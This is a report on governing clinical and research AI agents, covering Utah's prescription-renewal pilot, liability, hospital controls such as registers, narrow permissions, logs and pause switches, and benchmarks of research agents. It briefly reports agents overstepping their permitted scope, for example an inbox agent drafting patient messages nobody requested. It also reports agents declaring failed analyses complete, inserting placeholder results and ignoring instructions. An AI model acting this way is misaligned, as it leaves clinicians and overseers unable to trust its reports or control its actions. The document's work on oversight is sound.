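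The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. Suppose a patient has developed kidney disease since her last prescription, and the agent's questions don't reveal it. Surescripts shows which drugs she has received but not her kidney tests, so the reviewer would probably approve the renewal too. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate if the doctors saw the agent's recommendation before forming their own view.

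Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The margin of error on the 91% would be about 3.5 percentage points either way if the doctors reviewed 250 recommended renewals, and about 8 points if they reviewed 50.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from each disagreement between the agent and a doctor as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

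In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, criticised the pilot for having no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which may provide evidence.

After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal. Its first term ran to October 2026. In its published answers, the office describes any extension as a separate decision and does not announce one.

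#### What 250 safe renewals would prove

Suppose a group of medicines completes the 250 renewals of phase one without serious harm to any patient. By the rule of three, the 3/*n* limit used earlier, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, the chance of 250 renewals in a row without serious harm is 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%.

At a rate of 1.2%, an agent that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month would seriously harm about 120 people each month. The true rate is probably far lower, because most of these drugs are fairly safe and most patients have already taken them for some time, but 250 cases are too few to show this. Another 1,000 harmless renewals in phase two would lower the upper limit to about 0.24%.

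Phase one also tests the agent and the doctor together. If the agent recommends a dangerous renewal and the doctor stops it, no harm is recorded. To judge whether the agent is ready to work without prior approval, the state should count the dangerous renewals that doctors stopped. It also needs to follow patients for long enough to detect delayed harm, because a bleed caused by a blood thinner might happen two months after the renewal, and the hospital that treats it may have no reason to tell Doctronic.

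### The medical board's objection

Utah didn't consult the board that advises on licensing doctors. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

They argued on medical grounds that a refill is a clinical decision. A doctor who renews a drug should check for side effects and new interactions, ask whether the drug still works, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without this reassessment, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years."

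The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the agent asks about most of the items on the board's list. They also pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal and that the board's role is advisory.

The point about approval addresses the risk in April but not the board's larger worry, because the pilot is meant to find out whether doctors can stop approving each renewal. John Whyte of the AMA, who raised the same concern about ADVOCATE, had objected when the pilot launched, according to Fortune (2026).

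The state has a better argument about what the agent would replace. According to its May memo, busy clinics often process renewals in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them after a limited look at recent results. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's permission. The memo also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. For a patient who can't get an appointment before her blood-pressure pills run out, a renewal from an agent that asks careful questions is probably safer than going without them.

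The memo acknowledges that these comparisons are limited, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her. Recent test results also matter most in long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic treats. The office still decided not to require access to the patient's full health record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask those who decline why. Leaving record access optional keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, but the agent will have the least information about these patients.

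The board and the state now discuss new proposals in a joint working group. This seems better than the original arrangement, because specialists can remove a risky drug from a list more easily before launch.

#### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah has expanded the programme quickly. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. Officials have also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

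August AI, like Legion, renews existing prescriptions. Nolla's agent goes further by diagnosing mild acne and prescribing creams for it. At first, two doctors must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to switch to weekly reviews after the fact once doctors agree with at least 95% of the agent's decisions and the agent has missed none of the conditions that require it to stop, such as pregnancy.

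Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who wrote the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, had warned of "scope creep", in which a tool's role expands after approval without the same scrutiny. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she adds that accepting one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended. Utah's expansion fits this second warning better, because each company needs its own agreement. Nolla's agent has more independence than Doctronic's, but a wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

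### Licensing the agent

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He thinks agents should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, though he doesn't oppose AI prescribing. In an article that TechTarget quotes, he argues that medicine standardised training to protect patients from "unproven practitioners", and that AI tools that work like clinicians also need a common test of readiness.

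Utah officials are considering something similar. Their slides for the medical board include a licensing model in which the FDA would evaluate an agent's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. The other long-term options they list are supervised work alongside a doctor, clinical trials, and monitoring throughout the product's life. A state could easily combine these options.

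A licence would have some advantages over Utah's individual agreements. At present, Legion must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time, Nolla must reach 95%, and Doctronic's agreement sets no minimum. Some variation makes sense because the drugs differ, but a common standard would make it harder for a company to negotiate an easy test. A licence could also give the medical board a formal role and the power to withdraw permission.

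Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison of AI agents with doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, summarises the six principles he published in September. Sharfstein describes an agent as "a technology product sold for profit", which can affect more people in a day than any licensed clinician. He therefore wants independent checks on companies' promotional claims and careful control over how agents are used.

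A doctor who renews 20 prescriptions a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes a mistake about once a week. An agent with the same error rate that renews 20,000 a day makes 200 mistakes a day. Medical boards mostly investigate individual doctors after complaints, which would be far too slow for a fault in an agent.

Licensing also relies on facts about people that don't hold for software. A doctor's skills change gradually, so a board can reasonably assume that the person it examined five years ago is still competent, but a company can replace an agent's foundation model overnight. Fear of losing a licence makes doctors careful. An agent has no career to protect, so any penalty has to fall on the company or its staff.

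Examinations would add little, since language models passed the US medical licensing examination years ago and still skip necessary steps in simulated consultations. The proposed residency would be more useful, because an agent would be allowed to work independently only after supervised work on real cases. The FDA's clinician-style tests use the same idea without calling the result a licence. A state could also reserve the term "licence" for people while requiring a residency for each product and each major update.

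Sharfstein emphasises how people use an agent, which both licences and device clearance can miss. An agent that adjusts blood-pressure drugs may work well when a patient's own doctor recommends it and sees the results, but the same software may be riskier for someone who finds it online. Doctronic's service is closer to the second case, because patients can use it without telling their usual doctor.

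### Keeping a professional in charge

The AMA published a framework for clinical agents in October 2026. Its main principle is that an agent performing clinical work must be supported by evidence and must keep performing well (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The framework's four questions cover what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

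The framework's first questions have fairly clear answers for Doctronic's agent, which renews listed drugs for patients whose condition is stable. The contract shows why accountability is harder to establish. The framework isn't binding, but hospitals could use its questions when they negotiate with a vendor.

California's legislature took a stricter approach to mental health. Its bill SB 903 would limit AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supporting work. Unless a licensed professional reviews and approves the result, an AI system could not:

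- make therapeutic decisions
- hold therapeutic conversations with patients
- produce assessments, diagnoses, recommendations or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
- screen patients or judge how urgently they need care

The bill makes two exceptions. An AI system may talk with patients on its own if the FDA has authorised it for that purpose and it complies with federal health privacy law, but it may not make therapeutic decisions. It may also score a standard questionnaire and send the result to a professional. For example, the software can calculate that a patient scored 18 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire, but it can't decide that she can wait three weeks for an appointment.

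Before the final amendments, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create "a clinician bottleneck" in a field that already lacks staff. The concern is reasonable, because a patient who waits weeks for a professional to read her score may get worse. But the bill requires a professional where a mistake, such as software missing a suicide risk, could be most dangerous.

The legislature passed SB 903, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September 2026 to sign or veto it. A company would need to confirm his decision before treating these terms as law.

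Utah and California differ most on whether an agent can gain independence through its performance. In Utah, it can do so by agreeing with doctors over hundreds of cases. Under California's SB 903, a professional would still have to approve an agent's therapeutic decisions even after years of perfect performance.

### Who pays when a patient is hurt

Imagine that a woman takes apixaban to prevent a stroke. She has noticed black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, but blames something she ate. When an agent asks about side effects, she says she has had none, and it renews her prescription. Two weeks later she is in hospital with a serious bleed.

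Whom she could blame depends on what went wrong, and more than one answer may apply.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What her lawyer might argue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never asked specifically about signs of bleeding | The company that built the agent | The product was defective, or the company was careless |
| A doctor approved the renewal without reading her answers | The doctor, and perhaps the doctor's employer | Malpractice |
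| A hospital connected the agent to an out-of-date list of her medicines | The hospital | The hospital was negligent in installing or supervising it |
| An update to the foundation model made the agent skip a question | The model's developer, or the agent's builder if it didn't retest | Either company was careless; their contract may decide who finally pays |

She would first have to find out which of these happened from records that the company and the hospital hold. Doctronic's agreement would help her because it requires the system to log every decision point. The law would help less. Mello observes that courts have not worked out who is liable for this kind of error, mostly because few patients have brought such claims.

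#### What Utah's contract leaves unclear

Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error by the agent injures a patient. The agreement preserves a patient's right to any legal remedy against the company, but the company tried to limit that right in its terms of service. The May memo quotes a clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another provision limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees, though a patient's hospital bill for a serious bleed could be hundreds of times larger.

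The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The office now says in its published answers that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money to pay claims. Doctronic says it has such a policy. These changes address much of Mello's criticism, although no court has tested them.

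Every renewal goes out under a doctor's name and licence, and the office describes that doctor as an accountable practitioner whose licensing standards are "untouched". However, in the signed agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the agent, acts only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue, but the state would have given up much of its power to discipline the doctor.

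This matters little while a doctor reads every case. In the later phases, one doctor's name could appear on thousands of renewals the doctor had not seen in advance. Holding the doctor responsible for each one would be unfair and would do little to improve the agent, because the doctor can't rewrite its questions. Yet if the doctor has no real responsibility, the name on the prescription gives patients and pharmacists false reassurance. A fairer rule would hold doctors to duties they can perform, such as approving a sound protocol, reviewing the required sample and stopping the agent when the sample reveals a problem.

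#### Sharing the liability

Several proposals would divide responsibility by what each party controls. In Bihorac's reading of Sharfstein's principles, the FDA is responsible for the product and a licensed professional for the patient. This division describes oversight more than compensation, since a patient can't normally recover damages from the FDA for clearing a faulty device.

Under two related California bills, SB 903 and AB 2575, an employer that requires staff to use an AI tool would be responsible for how it deploys the tool, according to Bihorac. Suppose a clinic orders its therapists to use screening software and gives them two minutes to check each result. If a therapist misses a warning sign, the clinic would find it harder to put all the blame on the therapist, and it would have a financial reason to allow more time for checking. The rule would do less to settle a dispute between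 the clinic and the software's developer.

A legislature could let an injured patient recover the full amount from any party that contributed to the harm, leaving the companies and the hospital to divide the cost among themselves. The patient would no longer have to prove exactly how much of the fault lay in the model, the agent or the hospital's records. But a small clinic might end up paying for a large developer's mistake if its contract with the developer was weak. Hospitals would therefore have to negotiate over logs, notice of updates and insurance while they could still refuse to buy the agent.

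## What can a hospital do to keep its agents under control?

A hospital can limit what an agent's software can access, name a person responsible for the agent, record what it does and prepare to switch it off. Most of these controls come from ordinary computer security, and hospitals already apply several of them to their staff. Guides published in 2026 explain how to adapt them to agents, but there is little evidence yet on how well the full set works.

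### Why approval committees miss what agents do

Many hospitals have a committee that must approve AI software before staff use it. If the software scores a patient's risk of kidney failure, the committee asks how accurate the score is and where doctors will see it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, argues that most of these committees' rules suit software that advises but don't cover software that acts. A committee could approve an accurate agent without asking how old its data may be when it acts, or who can stop it at night.

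Agents are also hard to review in advance because they can work for days and change course, as *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* points out. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an inbox agent that is permitted only to route messages but infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. The message may be sensible, but nobody assessed the agent for drafting messages to patients.

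### Agents that nobody owns

Staff can now create agents faster than a committee can review them. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that in March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, which lets any health-system employee set up an agent without writing code. The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI (2026), whose members include hospitals and software companies, reports that at one health system, agents built with approved tools of this kind outnumbered uses that had passed formal review by about three to one.

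*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, commissioned by Imprivata, which sells digital security. Of those surveyed, 72% said that people in their organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department, and 28% had agents in routine use. The 72% includes AI tools that aren't agents, so the share of hospitals with unapproved agents is probably lower.

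*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes the problem of "agent sprawl". Two departments might each build an agent to follow up on overdue blood tests, so that one patient receives conflicting messages. If the nurse who built one of the agents changes jobs, it may keep running with all its permissions and nobody checking it.

Even a simple tool can cause trouble this way. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. It got in without any break-in, through the personal calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there.

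### Register, identity and permissions

A hospital can keep a register of its agents that lists each one's purpose, permissions, model version and owner. The owner, who might be the head of the clinic that uses the agent, decides when to change or retire it. Xu and colleagues separate this job from clinical responsibility, which stays with the licensed professional who approves a treatment. Prakash and colleagues would also give each agent an expiry date and cancel its access automatically when the agent is retired.

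Few hospitals seem ready for this. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies for keeping an inventory of their AI. A register also covers only the tools the hospital knows about, so it would have missed the Ontario note-taker. A hospital therefore also needs to search for unlisted tools and remove departing staff from meetings.

Each agent also needs its own login. If an agent uses a doctor's login, the record will show the doctor's name beside actions the doctor never saw, and the hospital can't lock out the agent without locking out the doctor. Only 17% of the executives in the Imprivata survey thought their existing ways of managing identities would work for agents unchanged (Gliadkovskaya, 2026, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*). *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European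 Union AI Act* proposes that each time an agent accesses a patient's record, the access be tied to a stated purpose, the agent's own identity and a responsible person or organisation.

That login should give the agent as little access as possible. A standard called SMART on FHIR, which connects outside software to health records, can restrict an agent to reading certain kinds of data, such as laboratory results, for certain patients during one session. The record system blocks any other request, whatever the language model writes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that vendors often ask for broad access because it makes installation easier, and advises hospitals to negotiate the scope of access before they buy.

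### Deciding which actions need approval

A hospital can limit what an agent does with its permission to write in the record by sorting actions into those the agent may take alone, those a clinician must approve and those it may never take. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* would let an agent read records without approval but require a clinician to approve each order and each change to a medication list. CHAI recommends that an identified person confirm an agent's output before it enters the record, and that the record mark what the agent added or changed.

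Some jobs don't need an agent. CHAI advises using fixed, tested software where it can do the work, because unnecessary autonomy adds cost and complexity. A program of a few lines can send a reminder when a test is 30 days overdue, and staff can predict exactly what it will do.

### Logs, updates and the off switch

A useful log lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct a decision. It should record which agent acted, for which patient, what data it read and when, what it did, which version of the model it used and who approved the action. The agent's stated reasons are worth keeping too, but a language model's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice. In the survey of 650 leaders, only 22% were confident they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days.

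Hospitals can make logging easier by sending every request to a language model through a single gateway. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* describes how Stanford does this with ChatEHR, which lets staff ask questions about patients' records. The gateway handles authorisation, logging and monitoring. It also gives the hospital one place to cut off a faulty model.

A hospital should keep its agent on a fixed version until a new one has passed the same tests, because a new foundation model can change an agent more than its builders' own work does. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded visits into entries in the patient's chart. On 823 cases, the first four versions had median scores of 83% to 84%, despite changes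 to the instructions and data formats. The median rose to about 95% when the team moved to newer foundation models. This update helped, but another could do harm. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe. If an agent is a medical device, some changes may also need a regulator's permission.

Agents can reach a good result through different sequences of steps, which complicates retesting. CHAI's *Agentic AI*, a testing framework, suggests comparing the steps in an agent's plan with an expert's judgement or a set of acceptable plans, rather than with one correct sequence. Between updates, the hospital can watch for drift by tracking simple figures, such as how often clinicians reject the agent's proposals or how many messages it sends to an unusual destination.

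*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* asks hospitals to decide, before they turn an agent on, what will make it pause automatically, who may pause and restart it, how staff will do its work while it is paused, and how often they will practise. Practice can reveal that the pause doesn't reach every part of the system, or that the plan depends on someone who doesn't work at weekends.

### A kidney-clinic agent

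A clinic might use an agent to follow 3,000 people with chronic kidney disease between visits. Damaged kidneys can let potassium build up in the blood, so these patients need regular blood tests, especially after a change of medicine. The table applies the three groups of actions in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* to this clinic and adds some other cases.

| Action | Tier | Reason |
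|---|---|---|
| Spot a missing blood test | Automatic | It changes nothing in the patient's care |
| Remind a patient about a test a doctor has ordered | Automatic | A doctor chose the test, and staff approved the wording |
| Close a reminder once the result arrives | Automatic | The laboratory record should show whether there is a result |
| Alert the on-call doctor to a dangerous potassium level | Automatic | A delay could be fatal, and a false alarm costs a few minutes |
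| Add a summary to the health record | Approval | Staff and other agents will rely on it |
| Order an extra test | Approval | The test may be needless, and someone must deal with the result |
| Change the dose of a blood-pressure drug | Approval | Some of these drugs raise potassium |
| Order a potassium supplement | Approval; forbidden if potassium is above 5.5 mEq/L | A supplement could then stop the heart |
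| Start or stop a drug that protects a transplanted kidney | Forbidden | The patient could lose the kidney |
| Change a dialysis prescription | Forbidden | Removing too much fluid can make blood pressure collapse |

The agent has no tool for the forbidden actions, though it can still tell a doctor that a prescription may need attention. Ordinary code enforces the potassium limit. A more cautious clinic might require approval for everything except spotting missing tests, but this would mean more work for its nurses.

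#### One wrong action

On Monday night the vendor installs a new foundation model. On Tuesday a patient has her blood taken because she has just started a higher dose of losartan, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium. The cells burst in the tube, which makes a potassium reading falsely high, so the laboratory rejects the sample and writes "please repeat". The new version of the agent treats this note as a result and closes her reminder, which the old version would have left open.

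Each night, a small program that doesn't use the language model checks that every closed reminder has a number in the laboratory record. Three of Tuesday's 60 closed reminders have none. The clinic's limit is two, so the program pauses the agent and pages the senior nurse who owns it. A person who checked five of the 60 at random would have had only a 23% chance of finding at least one error.

Pausing the agent cancels its login, which also stops any half-finished tasks. Its open reminders move to a list that two nurses work through by hand, and patients' replies go to the clinic's ordinary inbox. The laboratory still phones dangerous results to the on-call doctor, as it did before the clinic used the agent, because doctors must get these warnings even when the agent is off.

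The log identifies the three patients. The nurse phones the woman on losartan first. A new test shows a potassium level of 6.2, so a doctor stops the drug and sends her to hospital. The nurse reopens the other two reminders and arranges new tests. She marks the false closures as errors instead of deleting them, so that investigators can see what happened. She also tells all three patients about the errors.

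The clinic goes back to the old model and runs the three cases on both versions. Only the new version closes the reminders. As a lasting repair, the clinic replaces the language model's decision with ordinary code that closes a reminder only when the laboratory record contains a number. The clinic also adds the cases to its retest set, which might have caught the fault before installation if it had included a rejected sample. The nurse reports the incident to the hospital's safety team and to the vendor, since other clinics may be running the same version.

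### What the law already requires

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers part of this. Prakash and colleagues note that it requires controls on access to patient data, records of that access, and protection of the data from improper changes and interception. The kidney agent's restricted login and the log of records it opened fall under these existing duties. HIPAA contains nothing specific to agents, and it doesn't require the clinic to sort the agent's actions into tiers, retest it after an update or practise switching it off. A log kept for privacy might show that the agent opened the laboratory record but not why it closed the reminder.

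Most of the remaining controls are voluntary in the US. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on AI that recommends local testing and monitoring (American Hospital Association, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). The guidance is non-binding and also covers the reporting of safety events (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). The Joint Commission planned to follow it with a voluntary certification for the more than 22,000 organisations it accredits or certifies (HIT Consultant, 2025).

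Hospitals may also get less information from vendors. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that in December 2025 a federal health IT office proposed to stop requiring AI "model cards", which describe how a model works, under one of its certification rules.

### What hospitals have published

Duke University's health system has published one of the most detailed accounts of running such controls. Its Scout system searches one patient's record in several steps and answers questions with a citation for each claim. It doesn't recommend treatment or remember earlier tasks, so it carries much less risk than the kidney agent. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks in 11 months.

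Before the wide launch, Duke's security staff spent about four months examining Scout. They tried and failed to extract one patient's data while working in another's record. They also found that nobody could independently verify Scout's logs, so the team began copying every prompt and response into a separate hospital system.

Testing revealed two further defects. In rare cases, part of Scout could fail during a search and leave it to answer without evidence. The team moved the evidence check to just before Scout answers and now tests for this fault before every release. Clinicians also found that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The clinicians caught it before any faulty output entered a patient's chart. Scout now copies medication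 details word for word and may not calculate doses.

Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved instruction. One clinician can use a personal instruction and check each answer. Sharing it with up to about five people requires a success rate above 85% on at least five cases, and sharing it with up to about 20 requires at least 30 test runs. Only two of 752 saved instructions had completed approval for the whole health system. The five-case requirement is low, because an instruction that works just 70% of the time would get all five right about 17% of the time. Yeh and colleagues say that no one has independently validated the thresholds. Duke's checks did find faults, but Yeh and colleagues lack a complete record of incidents, so they can't tell how many faults the checks missed.

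The evidence for broader frameworks is weaker. Prakash and colleagues simulated three invented hospitals and found that their full set of controls cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no controls. They had assumed that the controls would detect 78% to 92% of problems, so a large reduction was almost guaranteed. Even so, only about a fifth of the simulated hospitals with these controls reached the second of four maturity levels within six months. That level requires hospitals, among other things, to name an owner for 80% of agents and to cancel a retired agent's access within 14 days. Li and colleagues describe their governance framework as a proposal that still needs testing in healthcare organisations, and the nephrology paper's tiers are also conceptual.

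### The cost to small hospitals

Computing is a fairly small part of the cost. Duke's model use cost an estimated $131,000 over the 11 months, and by September 2026 the median task cost nine cents. Testing a new version of Hyperscribe cost about $3,600 in computing, but writing and checking the standards for its 823 cases took clinicians 919 hours, or about 23 weeks of full-time work for one person. That time is worth about $92,000 at the roughly $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues' figures imply. The hospital can reuse the cases, but a rural hospital with a handful of doctors could not spare anyone to write them.

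It makes more sense for hospitals to share the work. WellSpan Health, whose nine hospitals mainly serve rural and small communities, develops AI with partners and sets clear criteria for going ahead or stopping, according to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). WellSpan now runs 21 AI tools. An independent hospital could join a regional network that maintains the test cases, then add a few dozen of its own to check local drug names and laboratory codes. Bettelheim reports that states are using federal rural health money to deploy AI, and that some, including Utah and Missouri, are also working on risk management and security training.

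A small hospital that runs few agents can still put the basic controls in place. The register can be a spreadsheet, and separate logins and narrow permissions mostly take time during installation. Finding staff who can take over an agent's work is harder. If nobody is available to do so at night, the hospital should run that agent only during the day.

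## How can research agents be kept scientifically reliable and accountable?

A research agent's mistake can stay hidden for years because other people build on the finding before anyone questions it, whereas a clinic may discover an agent's mistake within days, when a patient's blood test is abnormal. Institutions can reduce this risk by recording how the agent reached each result, choosing the analysis methods in advance, repeating important results independently and naming a scientist who is accountable for the results. Regulators have started to write rules for AI in drug development and manufacturing, but the main ones are still drafts.

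### How a research error reaches patients

Suppose an agent selects the wrong patients for a genetic analysis and links a harmless gene to heart failure. A company spends three years developing a drug that blocks the gene's protein, then tests it in 200 people, who risk side effects with almost no chance of benefit. When the trial fails, the company may never suspect the original analysis, because most experimental drugs fail anyway.

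A mistake in a drug's safety file could do harm sooner. Before a drug's first human trial, pathologists examine tissue from animals given the drug. If an agent drafts their report and leaves out liver damage at a middle dose, the company may choose too high a starting dose for people. An agent could also plan a trial with too few patients to show that a useful drug works, and nobody would then receive it.

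### How often agents get the science wrong

Several new tests require agents to redo published studies. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the raw data, research aim and methods from 20 computational biology studies. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced an average of 48% of each study's outputs closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. Across all models, the average was 36% on studies with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 10% on larger ones. The worst attempts often stopped early, repeated a failing step or contained placeholder results. Placeholders are especially dangerous because the next step may use them as real data.

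Newer models did much better on *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), which uses 25 studies published between July and September 2026, after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. The agents had to find the public data themselves and answer each study's question. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each matched the published finding in 94.7% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 93.3%. Better models probably explain only part of the difference in scores, because BioStudyBench mainly checks one estimate per study, whereas BixBench3 checks a chain of outputs.

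The same three models matched 40% to 51% of the findings without seeing any data. An agent that skipped the analysis and guessed would therefore often be right, but it would be most likely to fail on the unexpected findings that make research worthwhile. The researchers also caution that a wrong analysis can produce the right number, and that a sound alternative analysis can produce a different one.

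Agents are also inconsistent. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including Biomni, on 16 tasks that required measurements from microscope images. Each agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and attempted each task three times. For 40% of agent-task pairs, scores from repeated attempts differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Reviewers could not easily tell which attempts were correct. An AI judge's ratings of how carefully each agent had worked were only weakly related to accuracy, and a cell biologist's ratings of 20 attempts were unrelated to it. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced seven results that scored below 0.1, and each time the agent reported that the work was complete. Reading an agent's code and report is therefore a weak check. A laboratory could learn more by adding images that a person has already measured and comparing the agent's answers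 with those measurements.

Other tests help explain the errors. *OmicsBench* (2026) found that agents tended to follow their own habits instead of the instructions, most often by using their own criterion to select results. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), leading agents usually completed standard analyses but did little to check their input files.

### A genetic study of hypertension

Choosing the wrong criterion also caused trouble in a real hospital study. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that NVIDIA built and tested with China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan. Its agent, NemoClaw, used genetic data and health records from 286,422 people to carry out a genome-wide association study of hypertension (high blood pressure). Such a study compares the DNA of people with and without a condition at a very large number of positions.

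#### Approval and data access

The hospital's research ethics committee approved the study, and the participants had given written consent. The work then proceeded as follows:

1. A researcher sent NemoClaw a request in ordinary language through the messaging app Telegram.
2. NemoClaw drafted an analysis plan, including the database query that would select the patients.
3. The research team approved the query and the launch of the analysis.
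4. A separate program, called the broker, ran the work inside the hospital's protected systems.
5. The broker returned counts, summary statistics and charts. NemoClaw used these to check the work, correct errors and draft a paper.

The agent never received individual patients' records, identifiers or clinical notes. Its language model ran on local computers, and it could not reach the internet until a team member approved a specific connection. The design still needs a minimum group size, because a count of one or two people with a rare disease could identify them.

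The system also offers an optional AI review of research proposals. One set of models summarises a proposal, compares it with earlier work, scores its merit and ethics, and rewrites it, while other models check each result. Across 18 proposals from fields including biology and robotics, the checking models flagged 852 faults in these results. About half were missing or vague content, and a quarter were new material that the rewriting model had added without marking it. The rewriting model never passed the checks on its first attempt. These checks seem useful, but the checking models could also have made mistakes.

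#### What human review found

NemoClaw first identified hypertension from blood-pressure readings, while the hospital's experts used diagnosis codes and prescriptions. The team compared the two sets of labels and found 3,950 people whom only the agent had classed as hypertensive.

The team asked NemoClaw to check these people's prescriptions, and only 125 had received a drug for high blood pressure. The team then told the agent to remove the others from the hypertensive group and run the study again. But 2,911 of the 3,950 had readings above the usual threshold of 140/90, and some of them may have had undiagnosed hypertension. The correction made the agent agree with the experts, but it may not have made every label more accurate.

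NemoClaw found one serious error in its own work. It had coded people as 0 or 1, but the genetics software used 1 and 2 and treated 0 as missing, so the software excluded every sample without warning. In an earlier project, the agent had produced charts that did not reflect valid results.

#### How the results compared

After the correction, the agent and the experts found the same main genetic regions, including *FGF5*, *ATP2B1* and *FTO*, with effects in the same direction. Researchers already knew that these regions affect blood pressure, and the agent had adopted the experts' definition. The match shows that the agent could run a standard analysis under supervision, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a new finding from the agent would be true.

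The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Huang, Liao and colleagues report 109,782 cases and 176,640 controls under the experts' definition, but their comparison table gives exactly those totals for the agent's original labels. Their corrected counts, 81,076 cases and 148,513 controls, match the numbers of people in that table who had no expert label. A reader therefore can't tell who was included in the final analysis. Only 56,833 people in the table had a label from both the agent and the experts, so the two disagreed on about 7% of them (3,950 people).

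This may be only a mistake in the write-up. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could settle the question, but NVIDIA and the hospital assessed the system themselves.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, gave GPT-5 more freedom in a setting where mistakes would do little harm. They used it to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Ginkgo Bioworks described "minimal human involvement" in a February 2026 press release, but *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, shows that people still did important work.

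| GPT-5 | Ginkgo's staff |
|---|---|
| Chose the ingredients to add to each mixture, and their amounts | Wrote the programs that controlled the robots |
| Analysed the results and designed the next round | Prepared, loaded and unloaded materials |
| Noted wide variation between identical mixtures | Changed the stock solutions to reduce it |
| Suggested new ingredients | Bought those that were available |

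Before the robots ran a design, software checked that it included control samples, repeated each mixture and used only permitted ingredients and volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed, because some failed these checks.

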